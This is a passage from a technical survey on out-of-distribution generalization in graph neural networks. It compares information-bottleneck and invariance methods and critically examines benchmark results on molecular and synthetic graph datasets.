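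A representation that preserves all the information in the input does not reduce the concept shift, so reducing it requires discarding some information. In a two-feature example from Federici and colleagues, removing the feature whose relation to the label is unstable reduces the shift, but removing the stable feature can increase it.

The two-piece example fits this pattern. With equal amounts of training data at (0.25, 0.15) and test data at (0.25, 0.80), the concept shift is 0.25 bits for a predictor that uses both pieces, zero for one that uses only the invariant piece, and 0.33 bits for one that uses only the spurious piece. For β between 0.108 and 0.390, the bottleneck keeps only the spurious piece and so makes the concept shift worse. Federici and colleagues describe discarding information as necessary but not sufficient, and note that the bottleneck does so "blindly", without using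 environments.

One alternative penalizes $I(Y; E|Z)$, the information that the environment E adds about the label Y once the representation Z is known. If only the environment and independent noise determine which data end up in the training set, this quantity limits the concept shift that remains in the representation. Like IRM, the penalty needs environment labels, and it can be computed only for the environments in the training data.

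### Combining invariance with compression

Compression can remove some spurious correlations that remain after comparing environments. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues distinguished FIIF from PIIF to explain why IRM works on some datasets and not on others. IRM improved on ERM by 50% on a version of the coloured digits where the colour adds information about a noisy label (PIIF), but did no better than ERM on a version where the digit's shape contains all the information about the label (FIIF).

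A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the invariant feature x be 0 or 1 and equal to the label. The spurious feature s, also 0 or 1, matches x in more than half of the examples in every training environment. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

$$w_x x + w_s s \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}(w_x + w_s)$$

Every classifier in which $w_x$ exceeds the absolute value of $w_s$ gets all the training examples right. If the loss is the error rate, they all satisfy the IRM constraint, and adding environments of the same kind doesn't exclude any of them.

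Some of these classifiers fail in new environments. Suppose the weights are 1 on x and 0.9 on s, with a threshold of 0.95. An input with x = 0 and s = 1 has a sum of 0.9, so the classifier correctly predicts 0. If s is 2 in a new environment, the sum is 1.8 and the prediction is wrong. Only a classifier with $w_s = 0$ avoids this error in every environment.

Compression selects that classifier. With a nonzero $w_s$, the weighted sum takes four values, and if s matches x 90% of the time, its entropy is 1.47 bits. With $w_s = 0$ it takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-IRM, the method of Ahuja and colleagues, therefore looks for the representation with the lowest entropy among those that predict well and satisfy the invariance constraint. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write its objective as

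$$\min_{w, \Phi} \; \sum_{e} H\big(\Phi(X^e)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \leq r, \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R^e(\tilde{w} \circ \Phi) \;\; \text{for every } e$$

Because the representation Φ is deterministic, its entropy equals the information it contains about the input. The limit r on the average risk excludes representations that predict poorly.

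In PIIF, the invariance constraint excludes most of the wrong selections. In the two-piece training environments (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20), with cross-entropy as the loss, the spurious piece's relation to the label differs between environments, so the constraint excludes every selection that contains it. That leaves the invariant piece and the empty selection, and a risk limit between 0.81 and 1 bit excludes the empty selection. If the loss were the error rate, the spurious piece would satisfy the constraint, because predicting the label it indicates is the best rule in both environments.

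Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM can succeed in linear classification under both FIIF and PIIF, provided that every value of the invariant features in the test data also occurs in training. Otherwise, several decision boundaries can fit the training data equally well but disagree on the new values. For molecules, this assumption would exclude test compounds whose activity comes from a functional group absent from the training set. Deng and Jia replace it with a weaker assumption, that any linear classifier optimal on the invariant features in training is also optimal on them in the test data.

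Deng and Jia also construct two cases in which IB-IRM selects the shortcut even with correct environment labels. In one, the spurious feature is −2 throughout one environment and 2 throughout the other. The invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus or minus 1, so its sign is also constant within each environment. That sign determines the label, apart from random noise, so a classifier that uses the spurious feature can do as well in these environments as one that uses the invariant feature. IB-IRM selects the spurious feature because it never varies within an environment and so has zero entropy there. In the test environment, the classifier is wrong half the time. A comparable chemical dataset would come from two projects, one with only active compounds on one scaffold and the other with only inactive compounds on a different scaffold.

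In the other case, the invariant feature takes six values and has an entropy of 2.58 bits, while the spurious feature takes one value per label and has an entropy of 1 bit. The spurious feature predicts every training label in both environments, and IB-IRM again selects it. The resulting classifier is wrong on every example in a test environment where that feature's relation to the label is reversed. As in the example of six functional groups and a scaffold, IB-IRM penalizes the invariant feature for carrying more detail than the label needs.

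Comparing the training environments can't reveal either shortcut, so Deng and Jia's method, CSIB, adds counterfactual inference. They prove that it recovers the invariant features in their linear setting, even from a single environment. CSIB would be hard to apply to a molecule because it requires knowing how a change in the graph would affect the label.

### Compressing relations between graphs

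Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Individual and Structural Graph Information Bottlenecks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the bottleneck to pairs of graphs as well as to single ones. (This is a different team from the one behind MoleOOD.) Their method, IS-GIB, has no subgraph extractor. It compresses the vector $h_G$ that a GNN computes for a graph or node:

$$\max \; I(Y; h_G) - \beta\, I(G; h_G)$$

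It also calculates how similar the graphs in a batch are to each other. For N graphs, the function $\mathcal{R}$ returns an N × N matrix of pairwise similarities, by default inner products. Three graphs labelled A, A and B have a label matrix with a 1 for each pair of matching labels and a 0 for every other pair. IS-GIB applies a second bottleneck to these matrices:

$$\max \; I\big(\mathcal{R}(Y); \mathcal{R}(h)\big) - \beta\, I\big(\mathcal{R}(G); \mathcal{R}(h)\big)$$

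This encourages graphs with the same label to have similar vectors even if they come from different domains, much as CIGA's contrastive loss does for subgraphs. It also discourages the vectors from reproducing other similarities between the input graphs. The method generates virtual environments at random within each batch, so it doesn't need known ones.

The printed training loss doesn't match these objectives. It estimates the information about the input with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which gives a lower bound for any scoring function, and includes the estimate with a minus sign. Minimizing this loss raises the bound, so the network learns to preserve information about the input graph. Either the formula has a sign error or the method's gains don't come from compression.

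Yang and colleagues report the best average score in every comparison:

| Dataset | ERM | IS-GIB | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.73 | 89.15 | Noise added to node features |
| Citeseer | 88.74 | 93.90 | Noise added to node features |
| Twitch-Explicit | 56.33 | 58.68 | Networks from different regions |
| Facebook100 | 51.61 | 54.88 | Networks from different universities |
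| Gossipcop | 70.04 | 75.44 | Random split |
| Politifact | 71.19 | 75.12 | Random split |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Twitch-Explicit, which uses ROC-AUC. The last four rows are unweighted averages over three choices of training and test data.

These datasets are a weak test of whether IS-GIB removes spurious correlations. The noise in Cora and Citeseer is random and unrelated to the label. In Gossipcop and Politifact, where the task is to recognize fake news from how it spreads on Twitter, the random split introduces no deliberate shift, and the results have standard deviations of about 3 to 7 points between runs. Twitch-Explicit and Facebook100 test on unfamiliar networks, but the gains over ERM are only about 2 to 4 points.

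Yang and colleagues also added the terms of the loss one at a time. On Cora, the term for information between a graph and its vector raised accuracy from 82.73% to 85.74%. Matching the similarities between vectors to those between labels raised it to 87.63%, and the last term, on similarities between inputs, raised it to 89.15%. Because of the reversed sign, it is unclear whether two of the terms helped by removing information or by preserving it.

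### Separating redundant from unique information

Halder and colleagues question whether ordinary mutual information is the right quantity to optimize. CIGA's second version rewards all the information that the remainder $\hat{G}_s$ contains about the label. Some of that information may be redundant because it is also in the selected subgraph $\hat{G}_c$. The rest is unique to the remainder, and rewarding it may push the extractor towards the wrong split.

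Mutual information can't separate the two. Suppose A and B are both exact copies of a binary label Y. Each contains 1 bit about Y, all of it redundant. Now suppose instead that A and B are independent coin flips and Y records whether they differ. Neither contains any information about Y alone, but together they determine it. This kind of information is called synergy. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the total into four parts that cannot be negative:

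$$I(Y; A, B) = \mathrm{Red}(Y{:}A,B) + \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}A|B) + \mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B|A) + \mathrm{Syn}(Y{:}A,B)$$

The information in A alone is its unique part plus the redundant part, and the same goes for B. Ordinary mutual information thus supplies three equations, for A, for B and for both together, but there are four unknowns. A definition of one part has to supply the fourth. Halder and colleagues use one by Bertschinger and colleagues:

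$$\mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}A|B) = \min_{Q} \; I_Q(Y; A|B)$$

The minimum is over all joint distributions Q that preserve Y's relation to A and Y's relation to B. Information counts as unique to A only if it remains under every such Q.

For the earlier examples, this definition gives the following values in bits:

| Data | Redundant | Unique to $G_c$ | Unique to $G_s$ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 (FIIF) | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
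| Two-piece, (0.25, 0.15) (PIIF) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Two-piece, (0.15, 0.25) (PIIF) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Halder and colleagues prove that the spurious part never has unique information under FIIF. Under PIIF, either part can have more unique information than the other. In the middle row, the invariant part has none, because misreading the spurious part one time in seven would raise the spurious part's error rate from 15% to 25% and make it exactly as informative as the invariant part.

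Their method is called RIG (redundancy-guided invariant graph learning). It keeps GALA's constraint, which compares graphs that an assistant model predicts correctly with graphs that it gets wrong, and changes what the extractor maximizes:

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) + \mathrm{Red}(Y{:}\hat{G}_c, \hat{G}_s) \quad \text{such that} \quad g \in \arg\max I(\hat{G}_c^p; \hat{G}_c^n|Y)$$

The new redundancy term helps under FIIF. In Spurious-Motif, selecting the motif scores 1.58 + 1.02 = 2.60 bits, compared with 2.03 for the base and 1.58 for the entire graph, so the term rewards leaving the base in the remainder. In the PIIF dataset (0.25, 0.15), however, the correct split scores 0.38, compared with 0.49 for the entire graph and 0.58 for the swapped split. Redundancy has the same value whichever of the two pieces the extractor selects, so it can't identify the invariant one. In this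 case, identifying that piece depends entirely on the constraint that RIG takes from GALA.

Redundancy is also hard to compute, so RIG uses a lower bound called intersection information. This is the most that any variable Q can reveal about the label if Q can be computed exactly both from $\hat{G}_c$ alone and from $\hat{G}_s$ alone. Training begins with a warm-up on the ordinary prediction loss and then alternates between two steps. In one, RIG freezes the extractor and trains two GNNs, one for each part. The GNN for the remainder learns to predict the label, and a squared penalty pushes the two outputs towards each other. In the other step, RIG freezes these GNNs and updates the extractor and the predictor with

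$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}_c, Y) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}_s, Y) + \lambda_3\, L_{cont}$$

$\hat{Y}_c$ and $\hat{Y}_s$ are the predictions from the selected part and the remainder, and $L_{cont}$ is GALA's contrastive loss.

The lower bound is uninformative for the examples in the table. Every combination of invariant and spurious pieces occurs in these data, so the only variable that both pieces determine exactly is a constant, and the intersection information is zero. The squared penalty lets the two outputs differ somewhat, so RIG can still learn something, but it then no longer estimates the bound that justifies it.

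The table shows Halder and colleagues' test results as percentages. In each two-piece dataset {a, b}, a is the strength of the invariant correlation and b is the strength of the spurious one. The DrugOOD column is an unweighted average of six ROC-AUC scores.

| Method | a = 0.8, b = 0.6 | a = 0.8, b = 0.7 | a = 0.8, b = 0.9 | a = 0.7, b = 0.9 | DrugOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.36 | 74.64 | 50.77 | 42.09 | 68.29 |
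| GSAT | 81.25 | 79.12 | 46.71 | 36.45 | 70.25 |
| GALA | 83.25 | 81.43 | 76.51 | 64.44 | 72.39 |
| RIG | 83.03 | 82.05 | 77.82 | 65.56 | 72.88 |

RIG and GALA both score far higher than ERM when the spurious correlation is strong. They differ by at most 1.3 points on the two-piece datasets and by an average of 0.5 points on DrugOOD, and most of the individual differences are smaller than one standard deviation. On the coloured digits, RIG scored 69.00% and GALA 68.95%. On {0.7, 0.9}, RIG's 65.56% is below the 72.50% that Chen and colleagues reported for GALA in their original runs.

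An ablation on {0.8, 0.9} suggests that estimating the redundancy contributes little. Accuracy was 77.00% without that step and 77.82% with the full method, with standard deviations close to 2 points. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that RIG isn't consistently better on the easier datasets and suggest that the approximation of redundancy may be responsible.

They also decomposed the information in RIG's predictions from the selected part and the remainder on {0.8, 0.9}. The selected part had 0.29 units of unique information, the remainder had none, and 0.14 units were redundant. They take this as evidence that RIG separates the invariant and spurious subgraphs well, but the remainder's accuracy suggests otherwise. Predictions from the remainder were correct for 56.77% of the test graphs, where the spurious subgraph is nearly uninformative and a purely spurious remainder would score about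 33%. GALA's remainder scored 33.33%. RIG therefore probably leaves part of the invariant motif in the remainder, which a reward for redundant information would encourage.

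## How much the methods gain on benchmarks

GALA beat ERM by almost 30 points on two-piece graphs with a strong shortcut, but by only about two points on six sets of real drug compounds. Chen and colleagues published both results in the same 2023 paper and used the same backbone, so the difference must come largely from the data. Most other methods gain even less on real data, and their ranking changes from one paper to the next.

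### How researchers build the shifts

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DrugOOD*, wrote a program that extracts datasets from ChEMBL, a public database with over 2.1 million compounds and 18.6 million records of their activity. The usual task is to predict whether a compound is active against a protein. The benchmark groups compounds into domains by assay, scaffold (core structure) or size (number of atoms), and the training and test sets share no domains.

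Names such as EC50-Scaffold also include the measure of potency used. EC50 is the concentration at which a compound has half its maximum effect, IC50 is the concentration at which it halves the target's activity, and Ki measures how tightly an inhibitor binds.

Ji and colleagues generated 96 datasets this way, with three levels of label noise called core, refined and general. The general level has the most data and the noisiest sources. Curators extract ChEMBL's activity values from journal articles by hand, and Ji and colleagues mention unit errors, repeated citations of one measurement, and values recorded only as above or below a limit. This noise lowers the best score that any method, including the oracle, can reach.

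Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built the other main collection, *GOOD*, to compare different kinds of shift in the same property, such as graph size. They chose one or two properties for each of 11 datasets, which gave 17 dataset-property pairs. Each pair has three splits, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift, for a total of 51.

For a covariate shift in real data, they sort the graphs by the property and cut the sorted list into training, validation and test sets. They generate synthetic graphs separately for each set. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) lists some of the resulting ranges:

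| Dataset and property | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, base | wheel, tree, ladder | star | path |
| GOOD-Motif, nodes | 6–45 | 20–75 | 68–155 |
| GOOD-SST2, nodes per sentence | 1–7 | 8–14 | 15–56 |

In GOOD-HIV, the size split has training molecules of 17 to 222 atoms, which presumably leaves the small molecules for the test.

In a concept shift, the same property values occur in training and test but correlate with different labels. Gui and colleagues create this correlation in real molecular data by selecting which graphs to include. For example, if a scaffold group has 100 active and 100 inactive molecules, keeping all the active ones and only 11 inactive ones makes about 90% of the group active.

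Neither kind of split completely isolates one type of shift. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that creating a concept shift also changes the distribution of graphs. Their covariate splits assume that the chosen property is unrelated to the label, which is doubtful for graph size in datasets where the class balance varies with size. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that the two shifts can be properly separated only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features.

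The remaining three tests are older. In the TU size splits, the training graphs are small and the test graphs are large. The graphs come from two molecule datasets (NCI1 and NCI109) and two protein datasets (PROTEINS and DD). CMNIST-sp is the set of coloured digits whose colour mostly indicates the wrong class during testing. It has two classes, whereas in GOOD-CMNIST the model has to recognize the digit itself and the test colours are new. Graph-SST consists of sentence graphs labelled by sentiment. Chen and colleagues trained on graphs with a high average degree and tested on graphs with a low one, whereas GOOD-SST2 splits sentences by length.

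### What the scores and the oracle measure

DrugOOD and GOOD-HIV use ROC-AUC, and most of the other tests use accuracy. The TU splits use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the label. On PROTEINS, 90% of the largest graphs belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class would have 90% accuracy on them but a Matthews coefficient of 0, by convention.

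Since the datasets differ in difficulty, a gain in points is hard to interpret on its own. A more comparable measure is the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{ERM}}{\text{oracle} - \text{ERM}}$$

Shuffling the training and test graphs together gives the oracle an advantage that no method can have under a real shift. After a scaffold split is shuffled, many test compounds have close relatives in the training set that the oracle can learn from. Its test set also contains a different mix of compounds. Part of the gap therefore comes from missing training examples, which no choice of subgraph can supply.

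A method can also score higher than the oracle, so the oracle isn't an upper limit. Chen and colleagues (2022) reported 64.45% for CIGA's second version on a Twitter sentiment dataset, where the oracle scored 64.21%. GOOD instead uses held-out graphs from the training distribution as its reference. This avoids training on test-like graphs, but the held-out graphs may be easier than the shifted ones.

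### GALA on synthetic and real graphs

The table shows GALA's results from 2023. The last column follows by arithmetic.

| Dataset | ERM | GALA | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece, {0.7, 0.9} | 42.73 | 72.50 | 78.38 | 84% |
| EC50-Assay | 76.42 | 77.56 | 84.77 | 14% |
| EC50-Scaffold | 64.56 | 66.28 | 82.66 | 10% |
| EC50-Size | 61.61 | 64.25 | 84.53 | 12% |
| Ki-Assay | 74.61 | 77.92 | 91.08 | 20% |
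| Ki-Scaffold | 69.38 | 73.17 | 88.58 | 20% |
| Ki-Size | 76.63 | 77.40 | 92.50 | 5% |
| Graph-SST2 | 81.54 | 83.60 | 91.40 | 21% |
| CMNIST-sp | 21.56 | 68.94 | 67.76 | 103% |

GALA achieves most of the oracle's gain on the two datasets with an artificial shortcut, but at most about a fifth of it on the others. On EC50-Scaffold, it gains 1.7 points, compared with 18 for the oracle.

Most of the gains on molecules are probably real. If each score is the mean of five runs, as on the two-piece graphs, GALA's lead exceeds two standard errors on four of the six DrugOOD splits and is smaller than one standard error on the other two, EC50-Assay and Ki-Size. Halder and colleagues later ran GALA themselves and found that it beat ERM by about four points on average across six DrugOOD splits.

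The gains may be small because the two kinds of test cause different errors. In two-piece graphs, the same few motifs recur in the test and only the shortcut's relation to the label changes, so a model that ignores the shortcut has everything it needs to predict the label. In a scaffold split, the test compounds have structures the model has never seen. If a familiar functional group behaves differently on a new ring, as −OH does in phenol, ignoring the old rings doesn't help much. In assay splits, different activity thresholds can also cause errors.

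CMNIST-sp gives the opposite impression, but its scores have to be compared with two baselines. With two classes, random guessing gets about 50%, while a model that relies only on colour gets about 10%. In 2023, DisC scored 50.26% (standard deviation 0.40), which Chen and colleagues call an impressive improvement but which is indistinguishable from guessing. In the 2022 experiments, CIGA's second version raised accuracy from ERM's 13.96% to 44.91%, a gain of 31 points but still below chance. Scores like these show that a model relies less on colour, but not that it recognizes the digit. GALA's 68.94% does show that it recognizes the digit, although its validation data had already revealed that colour was unreliable.

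### Rankings on DrugOOD

CIGA had the best score on all three DrugOOD splits in its own paper. Its second version beat ERM by 1.4 points with new assays, 0.9 with new scaffolds and 1.1 with new sizes, closing 5% to 10% of the gap. A year later, Chen and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the CIGA paper, used CIGA as a baseline for GALA. In those tests, CIGA beat ERM on only three of six splits.

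The next table summarizes those six splits. The averages are unweighted and follow from the published scores.

| Method | Splits where it beats ERM | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GALA | 6 of 6 | 72.76 |
| V-REx | 4 of 6 | 70.89 |
| CIGA | 3 of 6 | 70.80 |
| IRM | 3 of 6 | 70.74 |
| ERM | – | 70.54 |
| CAL | 4 of 6 | 70.42 |
| GSAT | 1 of 6 | 69.83 |
| XGNN | 2 of 6 | 69.45 |
| GIL | 2 of 6 | 68.95 |
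| GREA | 0 of 6 | 67.29 |
| MoleOOD | 1 of 6 | 65.25 |
| DisC | 0 of 6 | 55.66 |

Only GALA beats ERM by more than 0.4 points on average. MoleOOD, designed for molecules, trails ERM by five points. GSAT beats ERM only on Ki-Scaffold, by less than a point.

One reason may be the extractor itself. Trained with ERM alone, as XGNN, it lowered the average by about a point. On two-piece graphs where the invariant correlation was stronger, the same extractor had added more than six points. Selecting part of a graph helps when the rest is irrelevant, but in a molecule the discarded part may contain useful chemical information. CIGA scores 1.4 points higher than XGNN, so its contrastive loss seems to help, mainly by recovering what the extractor lost.

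The two CIGA results don't directly contradict each other. The 2023 comparison included only CIGA's first version, which had gained less than a point on each DrugOOD split in 2022. The 2023 comparison also used EC50 and Ki data, while the 2022 experiments probably used IC50, because ERM's scores in the 2022 paper (71.79, 68.85 and 66.70) are close to those that Qiu and colleagues later measured on IC50 data (71.63, 68.79 and 67.50). An advantage of about a point on one measure of potency evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

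Results from different papers aren't always comparable, even on datasets with the same name. On EC50-Assay, ERM scored 76.42 in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 67.39 in Qiu and colleagues'. This nine-point difference is larger than the gap between ERM and the oracle in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two teams may have used different noise levels of DrugOOD, different settings or both. Either way, subtracting one paper's baseline from another paper's result would give a meaningless gain.

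DIR beat ERM by six points on Spurious-Motif at bias 0.9 in its developers' experiments, but Chen and colleagues measured 41.90% for DIR and 49.64% for ERM on their version of the dataset. DIR's scores there had a standard deviation of more than nine points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### Changing the backbone instead of the method

Replacing the GNN can change benchmark scores more than replacing the training method. GSAT's original experiments used two GNNs. GIN sums the messages from a node's neighbours, and PNA combines several summaries of them, such as the mean and the maximum. The table gives ROC-AUC for MolHIV, a dataset on HIV inhibition, and accuracy in per cent for the other datasets.

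| Model | Spurious-Motif, bias 0.9 | MNIST-75sp | Graph-SST2 | MolHIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 38.57 | 95.74 | 82.73 | 76.69 |
| GIN with GSAT | 44.22 | 96.24 | 82.95 | 76.47 |
| PNA | 61.40 | 87.20 | 79.87 | 78.91 |
| PNA with GSAT | 57.01 | 93.96 | 80.92 | 80.24 |

On Spurious-Motif, GSAT raises GIN's accuracy by 5.7 points. Switching from GIN to PNA with no invariance method raises it by 22.8 points, and adding GSAT to PNA then lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. Plain PNA is therefore the most accurate of the four models on this dataset, although GSAT would look useful if it were tested only on GIN.

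Whether PNA is a better backbone than GIN depends on the data. PNA scores 8.5 points lower on the digit graphs, where GSAT recovers most of the loss, and about three points lower on the sentences. GSAT's benefit also depends on the backbone. On five smaller sets of molecules, GSAT raised PNA's ROC-AUC by one to four points on four sets and made almost no difference on the fifth.

Other architectures show the same effect. ASAP, a GNN that pools groups of nodes, has no special protection against shortcuts. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments on Spurious-Motif at a structural bias of 0.90, it scored 57.29%, above the first version of CIGA (51.78%) but below the second (63.41%). ASAP's standard deviation was 14.5 points, so some runs must have done far worse than its average.

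Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same backbone for every method. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't show whether the best method would still improve a backbone that already performs well under the shift.

### What the validation data reveal

Validation graphs can come from the training distribution or from a shifted one, and the choice can reverse which model looks best.

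Suppose a method is trained on the pooled two-piece data with error rates (0.25, 0.15), and some of its settings make it follow the shortcut. On validation graphs from the same distribution, a model that uses the shortcut scores 85% and one that uses the invariant piece scores 75%, so selection favours the shortcut. On validation graphs with error rates (0.25, 0.80), the scores are 20% and 75%, so selection favours the invariant piece. The training method is the same in both cases, so the information about which piece to trust comes from the labels in the second validation set.

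GOOD has both in-distribution and shifted validation sets. For GOOD-Motif, the shifted set contains graphs with a star base, which occurs in neither the training set nor the test set. This is reasonably realistic if a user has data from a third environment. In the size split, the shifted validation set gives more information about the test set, because its graphs have up to 75 nodes and the test graphs start at 68, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

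In *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GIL, selected all their models on shifted validation data. Their method, G-Splice, creates new training graphs by joining parts of existing ones, and they used the same validation data to choose which parts to join and how many. ERM has fewer settings to choose, so it can benefit less from this data. A fair comparison would report how many settings each method tried and its scores with both shifted and unshifted validation data.

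### Results on the size splits

The results below are Matthews coefficients on the TU size splits, from Chen and colleagues (2022). The size-invariant GNN is the version of Bevilacqua and colleagues' method with the highest average score. The WL kernel, which isn't a neural network, compares graphs by counting neighbourhood patterns much like the d-patterns that explain some errors on large graphs.

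| Method | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DIR | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Size-invariant GNN | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| WL kernel | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIGA, first version | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| CIGA, second version | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Oracle | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Averaged over the four datasets, CIGA's first version closes 56% of the gap to the oracle, its second version 43%, and the size-invariant GNN 31%. These shares are much larger than on DrugOOD, but the gap here is only about 0.15, and many of the standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.12. The clearest gain is on PROTEINS, where the first version scores 0.40 and matches the oracle.

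The table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that both versions of CIGA consistently and significantly outperform earlier methods, including those built for size shifts. The size-invariant GNN beats the first version on NCI1 and the second on DD, where the second also falls slightly below ERM. The WL kernel has the best score on NCI1, above even the oracle, but no predictive value on the two protein datasets.

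Li and colleagues repeated two of these tests with their own setup. CIGA again beat ERM, scoring 0.30 against 0.15 on DD and 0.23 against 0.16 on NCI1. DIR scored 0.42 on DD, more than twice its earlier result of 0.20. Both papers cite Bevilacqua and colleagues for the datasets, so the difference probably comes from the backbone or the tuning.

G-Splice did best on both, with 0.45 on DD and 0.37 on NCI1. Its advantage over CIGA is that it uses environment labels and creates training graphs of the sizes expected in testing. One trained extractor finds causal parts by comparing graphs that have the same label but come from different environments. Another finds environmental parts by comparing graphs that have different labels but come from the same environment. G-Splice then joins parts or whole graphs with generated edges. On GOOD-Motif, for example, joining four 25-node graphs gives a graph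 of 100 nodes, which is within the test range of 68 to 155. The joined graph's label is a weighted average of the labels of its causal parts. This makes sense for motifs but makes less sense for molecules, where an active group can lose its effect when its surroundings change.

On the GOOD-Motif size split, G-Splice scored 86.53%, compared with 51.74% for ERM and 45.36% for CIGA. Given advance knowledge that graph size would change, generating larger graphs worked better on this split than looking for an invariant subgraph.

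### Results on GOOD from 2024 and 2025

In 2022, Gui and colleagues compared ten methods, four of them designed for graphs, on all 51 splits. They found large gaps in performance between familiar and shifted data, and the ranking of methods depended on the kind of shift. On GOOD-HIV with a size shift, DIR did well under concept shift and poorly under covariate shift, although the molecules and the predicted property were the same.

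Li and colleagues, some of whom also built GOOD, ran more recent experiments on eight datasets with structural shifts, five of them from GOOD. CIGA beat ERM on five of the eight, V-REx did so on four, IRM on three, and DIR and GIL on one each. LISA, a data augmentation method that interpolates between training examples and doesn't look for a subgraph, also beat ERM on five. G-Splice beat ERM on all eight.

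GOOD-Motif, where the causal motif is known exactly, might seem the easiest place to settle which method works. Published accuracies on its unfamiliar bases disagree more than on most real datasets. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) and the IDG paper by Qiu and colleagues ran many of the same methods:

| Method | Li and colleagues, 2024 | *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* | Qiu and colleagues, 2025 |
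|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.66 | 60.93 | 63.80 |
| IRM | 70.65 | 64.94 | 59.93 |
| V-REx | 71.47 | 61.59 | 66.53 |
| DIR | 61.50 | 64.39 | 39.99 |
| GIL | 38.60 | 65.30 | 64.23 |

CIGA scored 45.59% in the first of these papers, 23 points below ERM, and 67.81% in the second, seven points above ERM. DIR's scores vary by 24 points across the table and GIL's by 27. Sui and colleagues report 81.44% for ERM, which is higher than every score shown here. ERM's standard deviation reached ten points in Qiu and colleagues' runs, so an average of three runs can easily be unrepresentative. But random variation alone is unlikely to explain differences above 20 points, so tuning and implementation probably matter too.

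The GOOD-HIV results agree more closely, partly because they aren't independent. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* and Qiu and colleagues report means for ERM, IRM, V-REx and DIR that are identical to two decimal places, so at least one paper apparently reused published figures. CIGA's results differ between papers, but its gain over ERM on the size split is 2.6 points in both Li and colleagues' paper and *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*. With new scaffolds, it gained 1.9 points in the former and nothing in the latter.

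IDG, published in October 2025, has some of the strongest results on both collections. Like IDG, the earlier method LIRS works without environment labels.

| Dataset and shift | ERM | LIRS | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-CMNIST, colour | 27.82 | 49.87 | 55.32 |
| GOOD-SST2, length | 80.52 | 82.48 | 83.67 |
| Twitter, length | 57.04 | 58.29 | 59.76 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 69.55 | 72.82 | 73.24 |
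| GOOD-HIV, size | 59.19 | 66.64 | 67.44 |
| IC50, scaffold | 68.79 | 69.78 | 69.97 |
| IC50, size | 67.50 | 68.32 | 69.02 |
| IC50, assay | 71.63 | 72.56 | 72.86 |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.98 | 68.17 | 68.32 |
| EC50, size | 65.10 | 67.23 | 68.03 |
| EC50, assay | 67.39 | 79.46 | 80.54 |

IDG beats ERM in every comparison in the table, by 27.5 points on the coloured digits and usually by one to four points on molecules and text. The exceptions are two larger gains on molecules, 8 points on GOOD-HIV with new sizes and 13 on EC50-Assay. Much of the EC50-Assay gain comes from a weak baseline, since ERM scored nine points higher on a dataset of that name in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Without EC50-Assay, IDG's average gain on DrugOOD is 2.0 points, about the same as GALA's in 2023.

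Qiu and colleagues claim the best score on 15 of 17 datasets, although their main table has only 13 columns. IDG leads LIRS by at most 1.1 points on the eight molecular splits, so its selection rule makes little difference there. On GOOD-HIV with new scaffolds, several unrelated approaches score almost the same: LIRS at 72.8, SNIGL (which adapts to the test graphs) at 72.8, IDG at 73.2 and G-Splice with a variance penalty at 73.3. ERM scores about 69.6 in each comparison. This agreement is better evidence of a repeatable gain than any single paper's ranking, and it suggests that these methods can currently add roughly three to four points on that split.

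All of these comparisons come from teams introducing their own methods. Li and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both used GIN backbones for graph classification, and neither team compared its method against a pretrained graph model or a graph transformer, in which nodes can exchange information without being neighbours. Given how much PNA changed the results on Spurious-Motif, the gains over GIN may not carry over to pretrained models or graph transformers.

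## Whether the extracted subgraph explains the prediction

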